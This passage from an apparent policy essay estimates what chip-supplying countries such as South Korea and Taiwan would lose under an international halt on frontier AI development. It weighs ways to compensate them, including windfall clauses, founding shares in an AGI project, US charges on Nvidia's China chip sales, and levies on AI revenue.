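In their example, world output is $268 trillion in 2060 and one company makes a profit of $5 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2,412 billion and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion:

*1% × 2,412 + 20% × 2,320 = $488 billion*

That would more than cover the $310 billion that South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan might lose in the first year of a hardware shutdown. But no company earns close to $5 trillion today. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so a company would owe nothing on its first $120 billion of profit. Nvidia made an adjusted profit of $117 billion in the year to January 2026 and would have owed little or nothing. At its latest rate of about $250 billion a year, it would owe $1.3 billion, which is what South Korea might lose in six days of a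 training-only halt. Anthropic and OpenAI would owe nothing, because each has less than $120 billion in revenue.

Lower thresholds would raise more money. If governments divided each threshold by ten, Nvidia would owe about $27 billion, a third of what the four countries might lose in the first year of a training-only halt. But the halt would also cut Nvidia's profit, and so the amount it owed. More fundamentally, a halt is meant to prevent the breakthroughs that would produce a windfall, so the clause would raise the most if governments never agreed to a halt.

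It is also late to ask for such a promise. A company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion could have made it in 2019 at an expected cost of less than $1 billion in today's terms. American courts generally let managers make gifts that seemed reasonable when they promised them. A company that is already very profitable would know roughly how much it was giving away, so its shareholders could object more easily.

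O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing windfalls might be better, and worry that companies would use loopholes or clever accounting to avoid paying. They still see advantages in a private promise, which needs no political majority and can send money abroad. The ability to send money abroad would matter to South Korea, because a company could pay an international fund without waiting for Congress to vote. But governments would have to pass new laws for a halt anyway, and could include a tax in them.

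### Founding shares for supplier countries

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes giving supplier countries part ownership of AI itself. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that ran communications satellites. Its founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which control essential parts of the chip supply chain.

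The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing," and later members could buy the remaining 23%. The founders would have to invest in proportion to their shares, so South Korea would be buying its stake rather than receiving it as compensation. If the project made a profit of $100 billion a year, the eight founders other than the United States would each receive an average of $1.9 billion a year, before subtracting their investment.

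The founders' votes may be worth more than their dividends. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders, so the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could block a decision if they voted together. However, the draft treaty in Forethought's appendix leaves out the requirement that six founders agree, and without it the four would have much less power.

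Forethought proposes a joint project to build AGI, whose members would ban frontier training outside it. The project's training runs might be three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so chip suppliers could profit greatly even if they had to sell their best chips only to the project. A halt would eliminate both that demand and the expected AGI profits. Supplier countries would then need shares in something else, such as today's AI companies or a new company with an exclusive licence to run permitted models.

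The rule on good standing would transfer to a halt more easily. A country would qualify by not attacking members and not training models with more than 10^27 operations without permission, a limit a thousand times higher than the one in MIRI's draft. It would receive a share of the profits, and would lose that share and all AI-related trade if it broke the rules. The payments would be small, though. Half of the 10% would be divided equally among countries and half by population, which would give Taiwan about 0.04% of the equity. Taiwan would receive $40 million from a profit of $100 billion, but would lose about $1.6 billion in the first year of even a training-only halt.

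Forethought also recommends that the other founders form a coalition before they negotiate with Washington. They could threaten to withhold lithography machines or sell them to China instead. The threat to sell to China would not be credible if China had joined the halt.

### Who has a claim on AI's profits

Research on international AI benefit-sharing gives reasons for paying other countries, though usually poorer ones. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary by Clare, Manning and Dennis of a 2025 report from the research group GovAI, describes sharing resources, access or profits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that sharing AI resources and technology could persuade states not at the forefront of AI to sign a safety treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes making access to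 advanced chips conditional on following the rules. These offers have little appeal for Taiwan, which makes the chips.

*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) gives supplier countries a better argument. It says that the country hosting a leading AI company may not have the only legitimate claim on the company's profits, since supply chains in other countries also contribute to AI's value. Possible remedies include royalties, taxes withheld where the revenue arises, and internationally governed funds.

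However, the same argument applies to workers, users, and the people whose writing and pictures trained the models, so it doesn't give South Korea a stronger claim than theirs. Chip companies have also earned record profits from their contribution already. The case for paying South Korea still rests mainly on the need for its cooperation.

### The American charge on chip sales to China

In April 2025, the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. That August, President Trump announced that sales could resume if Nvidia and its rival AMD gave the government 15% of the revenue. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia told investors the government had expressed an "expectation" of payment but had published no regulation requiring it.

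The charge raised little, if anything. Nvidia had sold about $50 million of H20s under licence by late October, according to Game Industry Library (2025), so 15% would have been about $7.5 million. Nvidia may not have paid even that. On 2 December 2026, its top lawyer, Tim Teter, told Congress he had informed the administration that Nvidia would not pay, because no law required it. News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026) notes that his statement does not establish whether anyone eventually paid.

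In December 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 to China in return for a 25% cut of the sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later testified that Trump had first asked for 50% and that Huang had offered 15%, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*. Nvidia has to bring the chips from Taiwan to the United States, where customs officers charge a 25% tariff on arrival and an independent laboratory tests the chips. Nvidia can then send them on to China.

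Nvidia's first H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of its $89 billion of data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026 (The Next Web, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips the following quarter, then stopped shipping them even though it still had American approval (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

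The only available estimate of what the government collected comes from a critic of the president. Taylor (2026), in *Trump got up to $1 billion from his Nvidia deal*, found $955 million of tariffs on this class of chips in customs statistics up to early November, and attributed between $600 million and $820 million of that to Nvidia. The $600 million figure is 25% of $2.4 billion. Taylor found no public account of where the money went. The full $955 million would cover less than five days of South Korea's estimated losses under a training-only halt.

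Officials could easily have expected much more. The Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 580,000 H200s. If each cost about $31,000, the price MIRI's draft used for an H100, the tariff on all of them would have raised $4.5 billion. A compensation fund budgeted on those licences would have run out of money when Nvidia stopped shipping.

### The legal objections

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the law on export controls forbids fees "in connection with" licence applications. The administration can argue that it breaks neither rule because it charges Nvidia a tariff when the chips enter the country. It imposed the tariff under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security. But the tariff exempts chips for American data centres, researchers, consumers and public agencies, so it may apply only to chips imported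 for re-export.

The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes the legality of the tariff as uncertain. The tariff's defenders can point out that it would not apply to chips made in the United States and might apply to some imports for domestic use. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that both the tariff and the 15% charge are illegal. The constitutional ban on export taxes may be a weaker argument against the 15% charge than against the tariff, because H20 chips went to China without passing through the United States.

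Nvidia has little reason to challenge the tariff, since it could lose its licences if it won. Dong thinks competitors, cloud companies and some American states could sue instead. Two Nvidia shareholders sued in January 2026, but only for company records. In November, the senior Democrats on Congress's two tax committees began an investigation. In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), they called the arrangement an apparent "unconstitutional export tax system."

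Congress could avoid most of these problems by taxing all permitted AI services, whether the customers were American or foreign. The Supreme Court has upheld general taxes that also fall on exporters, including a tax on corporate income. The president probably could not impose such a tax alone. In February 2026, the court ruled that the president's emergency economic powers do not include tariffs, and Section 232 covers only imports. Congress would also have to assign the money to a compensation fund in the same law, or South Korea's compensation would still depend on a later vote.

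### What a levy could raise

Anthropic's revenue is running at $68 billion a year and OpenAI's at about $50 billion. Other companies also sell AI services, but many bundle them with office software, advertising or cloud storage, so the total of $200 billion assumed here is only a guess. It leaves out chip sales and data-centre rents to avoid double counting.

The table shows how much a 10% levy on that revenue would raise, alongside the earlier estimates of losses. It assumes that customers keep spending the same amount under a training-only halt or a cap. In a shutdown, a fifth of the installed chips wear out each year, so average capacity in the first year is 90% of its starting level.

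| First year | Training-only halt | Cap at current output | Replacement-only cap | Hardware shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted AI revenue, $ billion | 200 | 200 | 200 | 180 |
| Yield of a 10% levy, $ billion | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Income the four countries lose, $ billion | 80 | 16 | 250 | 310 |
| Share of losses covered | 25% | 125% | 8% | 6% |
| Levy needed to cover all losses | 40% | 8% | 125% | 172% |
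| Levy needed if memory is valued at half today's price | 21% | 8% | 75% | 102% |

A levy could plausibly cover the full cost of compensation under a cap at current output, and a useful part of it under a training-only halt. It would fall far short under the two most severe designs.

The levy would cover a larger share of losses under a training-only halt than under a shutdown, and the gap would widen over time. Suppose the losses shrink by a quarter each year, as in the Gulf crisis section. By the fifth year, a 10% levy would cover about four fifths of the countries' remaining losses under a training-only halt. Under a shutdown, only a tenth of the original computing capacity would be left on average that year, and the levy would cover about 2%. The owners of the remaining chips could charge more because of scarcity, but even if prices doubled, the levy would cover only 4%. If governments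 also destroyed the installed chips, the levy would raise nothing from the start.

A 40% levy would equal the whole gross margin that Epoch AI used for Anthropic in 2025, but a training-only halt would remove a large expense. Anthropic spends perhaps $26 billion a year, or 38% of its revenue, on computing for research and development. A levy could redirect some of that money to the countries whose chips Anthropic used to buy. However, Anthropic has already promised much of the money to cloud companies under long contracts, and some of it comes from investors, who would have less reason to provide it after a halt.

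Taxing hardware sales would be easier to administer. Nvidia had revenue of $96.2 billion in the quarter to July (Nvidia 2026), so a 10% tax would raise about $38 billion a year if its sales continued at that pace. But the tax would make AI chips more expensive and reduce orders for the Korean memory and Taiwanese processors inside them, so suppliers would be paying for part of their own compensation. A replacement-only cap would also cut the tax revenue by about 70%, and a shutdown would eliminate it.

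Governments could instead charge for each hour a processor runs. A charge of 16 cents an hour on 14 million H100-equivalents, roughly the world's stock at the end of 2025, would raise about $20 billion a year. If inspectors were already tracking chips to enforce the halt, companies would find it harder to hide processors than to move revenue into another product. The charge would also cover openly available models, which people can run without paying the developer.

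### Would a halt make permitted AI more valuable?

The fur seal treaty worked because the permitted harvest grew. A levy on permitted AI would work the same way only if the halt raised revenue from permitted AI by at least as much as suppliers lost.

A training-only halt might help somewhat. If AI companies could sell all the capacity it freed, about a quarter more than they have now, without lowering their prices, permitted revenue would rise from $200 billion to $250 billion. They could give up at most 20% of it and still be no worse off:

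*(250 − 200) ÷ 250 = 20%*

The supplier countries would need 32% of revenue from permitted AI to cover $80 billion of losses, so no share would satisfy both sides. If negotiators valued memory at half of today's price, the losses would fall to about $43 billion and the minimum share to 17%, making a deal barely possible.

Even this is optimistic, because companies would probably have to cut prices to sell so much extra capacity. If customers bought 1% more for each 1% fall in price, revenue would not rise. Permitted revenue should also be compared with what companies would have earned without a halt. Both seal harvests were shrinking before the treaty, whereas AI revenue was growing quickly, and much of that growth probably came from better models. A halt is therefore more likely to slow the growth of permitted revenue than to speed it up.

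A levy would still be possible, but AI companies and their customers would be paying for safety. Governments would have to believe that the safety was worth the money, whereas the seal owners needed only to believe that there would be more seals.

Like the seal shares, a levy could continue for decades, so payers could still withhold money from a supplier that cheated in year 15.

### The temptation to permit more

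A country that receives a share of tool AI revenue gains whenever governments widen the definition of tool AI. Suppose South Korea gets 5% of the $200 billion a year earned from permitted AI, or $10 billion. If a looser definition allows more autonomous systems and raises that revenue to $300 billion, South Korea gets another $5 billion. AI companies and the governments that tax them would gain too. A government that permitted dangerous AI might see only higher revenue until something went badly wrong, whereas the owner of a seal herd who killed too many seals would have fewer to sell later.

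The American charge on chip sales gives some reason to worry that sharing revenue could lead a government to loosen its restrictions. Within four months of asking for a share of H20 revenue, the administration allowed sales of a more powerful chip for a larger share. Huang has since told Congress that Nvidia would pay 25% on its still more advanced Blackwell chips if the government asked. Trump has also talked about taking an equity stake in Nvidia, which would give the government another reason to approve sales. These events show a government negotiating payment for easing a security restriction, but they don't prove that the money changed the policy, because Nvidia was lobbying for access to China anyway.

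South Korea would favour a loose definition of permitted AI even without a levy, since its companies would sell more memory chips. Compensation that exactly replaced lost sales would remove this motive, because each extra dollar of sales would reduce the payment by a dollar. But it would also leave South Korea with no reason to find other buyers for the chips its idle factories could make.

If the fund owed South Korea a fixed $10 billion a year, a looser definition of permitted AI would not increase the payment, and South Korea would keep whatever it earned by selling chips elsewhere. But AI companies would still have a reason to lobby for a looser definition, because the levy rate would have to adjust to raise the same amount. If permitted revenue rose from $200 billion to $300 billion, the rate would fall from 5% to 3.3%.

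An independent body could decide what counts as tool AI. Its members should have no financial interest in the levy, and its budget should not depend on how much the levy raises. However, governments would appoint the members and could rewrite the treaty if they disliked the decisions. As one safeguard, the treaty could let the body tighten the definition alone but require both its consent and a large majority of governments to loosen it.

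Governments could also give the levy's beneficiaries a share only of revenue from kinds of AI that were legal when the treaty began. Revenue from anything permitted later would go to safety research or to countries with no chip industry. This would work only if accountants could separate old services from new ones, which would be hard when a company sold both in one subscription. Fixed payments and an independent body are simpler, and they work better together, because fixed payments reduce the recipients' temptation to push for looser rules and an independent body deals with the same temptation among companies.

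### Cash, shares, purchases or computing

Cash suits losses that are large at first and then shrink, such as those of equipment makers. A levy would take months to produce money, so payers would have to put an advance into the fund before the halt began, as the United States did for Canada and Japan in 1911.

Equity would spare South Korea from asking for money every year, but its value would rise and fall with AI profits, and it would renew the temptation to permit more AI. It would make more sense to use a small stake to give supplier countries votes on how the halt treats chips, and to cover most of the compensation with fixed payments.

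Guaranteed purchases would be most useful for memory. Payers could promise South Korean companies a minimum price without buying any chips. If the floor were $13, the March 2026 price of a common computer memory chip, a fall in price to $10 would cost the fund $3 a chip. If a training-only halt cut the September price of $26 by 20%, to about $21, the fund would owe nothing. South Korea would bear that loss but would be protected from a collapse in prices. The guarantee would need a cut-off date for new factories, like the ozone fund's.

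Governments paying compensation should not promise to buy AI processors or chipmaking machines, because the purchases would add to the stock of equipment that the halt was trying to limit. In a shutdown, nobody could use a purchase guarantee, so only cash would help.

Access to computing is a weak form of compensation for rich countries. At $2.20 an hour, the rent in the earlier data-centre example, 100,000 processors would be worth about $1.9 billion a year, not far below the Dutch loss under a training-only halt. Covering South Korea's $75 billion would take almost 4 million processors, more than a quarter of the stock at the end of 2025. The halt would probably also make computing cheaper, so the access would be worth less when South Korea received it.

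Cash should go to governments rather than companies. If payers compensated ASML directly for its lost profit, only about a quarter of the money would stay in the Netherlands. A government could use the same money to help workers and local suppliers and to replace its own lost tax revenue. It might still neglect the workers and suppliers, as the fur seal treaty allowed governments to do, so the agreement could require it to publish how it spent the money. Price guarantees would have to go to companies, because they sell the chips, but the government could tax any excess profit.

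### How to pay Taiwan

In its draft, Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join, but invites "Chinese Taipei" to become a member later. Taiwan's membership of the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory is a precedent for joining without recognition as a state. A compensation fund could use the same wording. China might accept it, but if China helped run the fund, it could delay payments to Taiwan whenever the two governments were in dispute.

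Paying TSMC would avoid the question of recognition but waste a lot of money. Because only about 41% of the company's profit stays in Taiwan, payers would have to give TSMC about $3.9 billion to make up the $1.6 billion that Taiwan might lose in the first year of a training-only halt.

A separate agreement between Taiwan and the United States looks more practical. They already negotiate without formal diplomatic relations, and in January 2026 they announced a trade and investment agreement, listed in JD Supra's *New Actions on Critical Minerals, Semiconductor Imports; Taiwan Trade Deal Terms Announced* (2026). Under a similar agreement, Washington could keep part of the levy it collected from American AI companies and pay it to Taiwan. China would have no vote on the payments, and $1.6 billion is small enough for the United States to provide alone. A replacement-only cap would raise the bill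 to about $22 billion, more than the 10% levy would raise in total.

Taiwan would then depend on a single payer that might use the money as leverage in other disputes. To reduce that risk, the United States could put several years of payments into a private trust before the halt began. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 preserves Taiwan's right to sue in American courts, so Taiwan could sue if the trustee withheld payments. The trust deed would have to define exactly what counted as a violation of the halt and specify who decided, because Taiwan would have no seat on the body that ran the halt.
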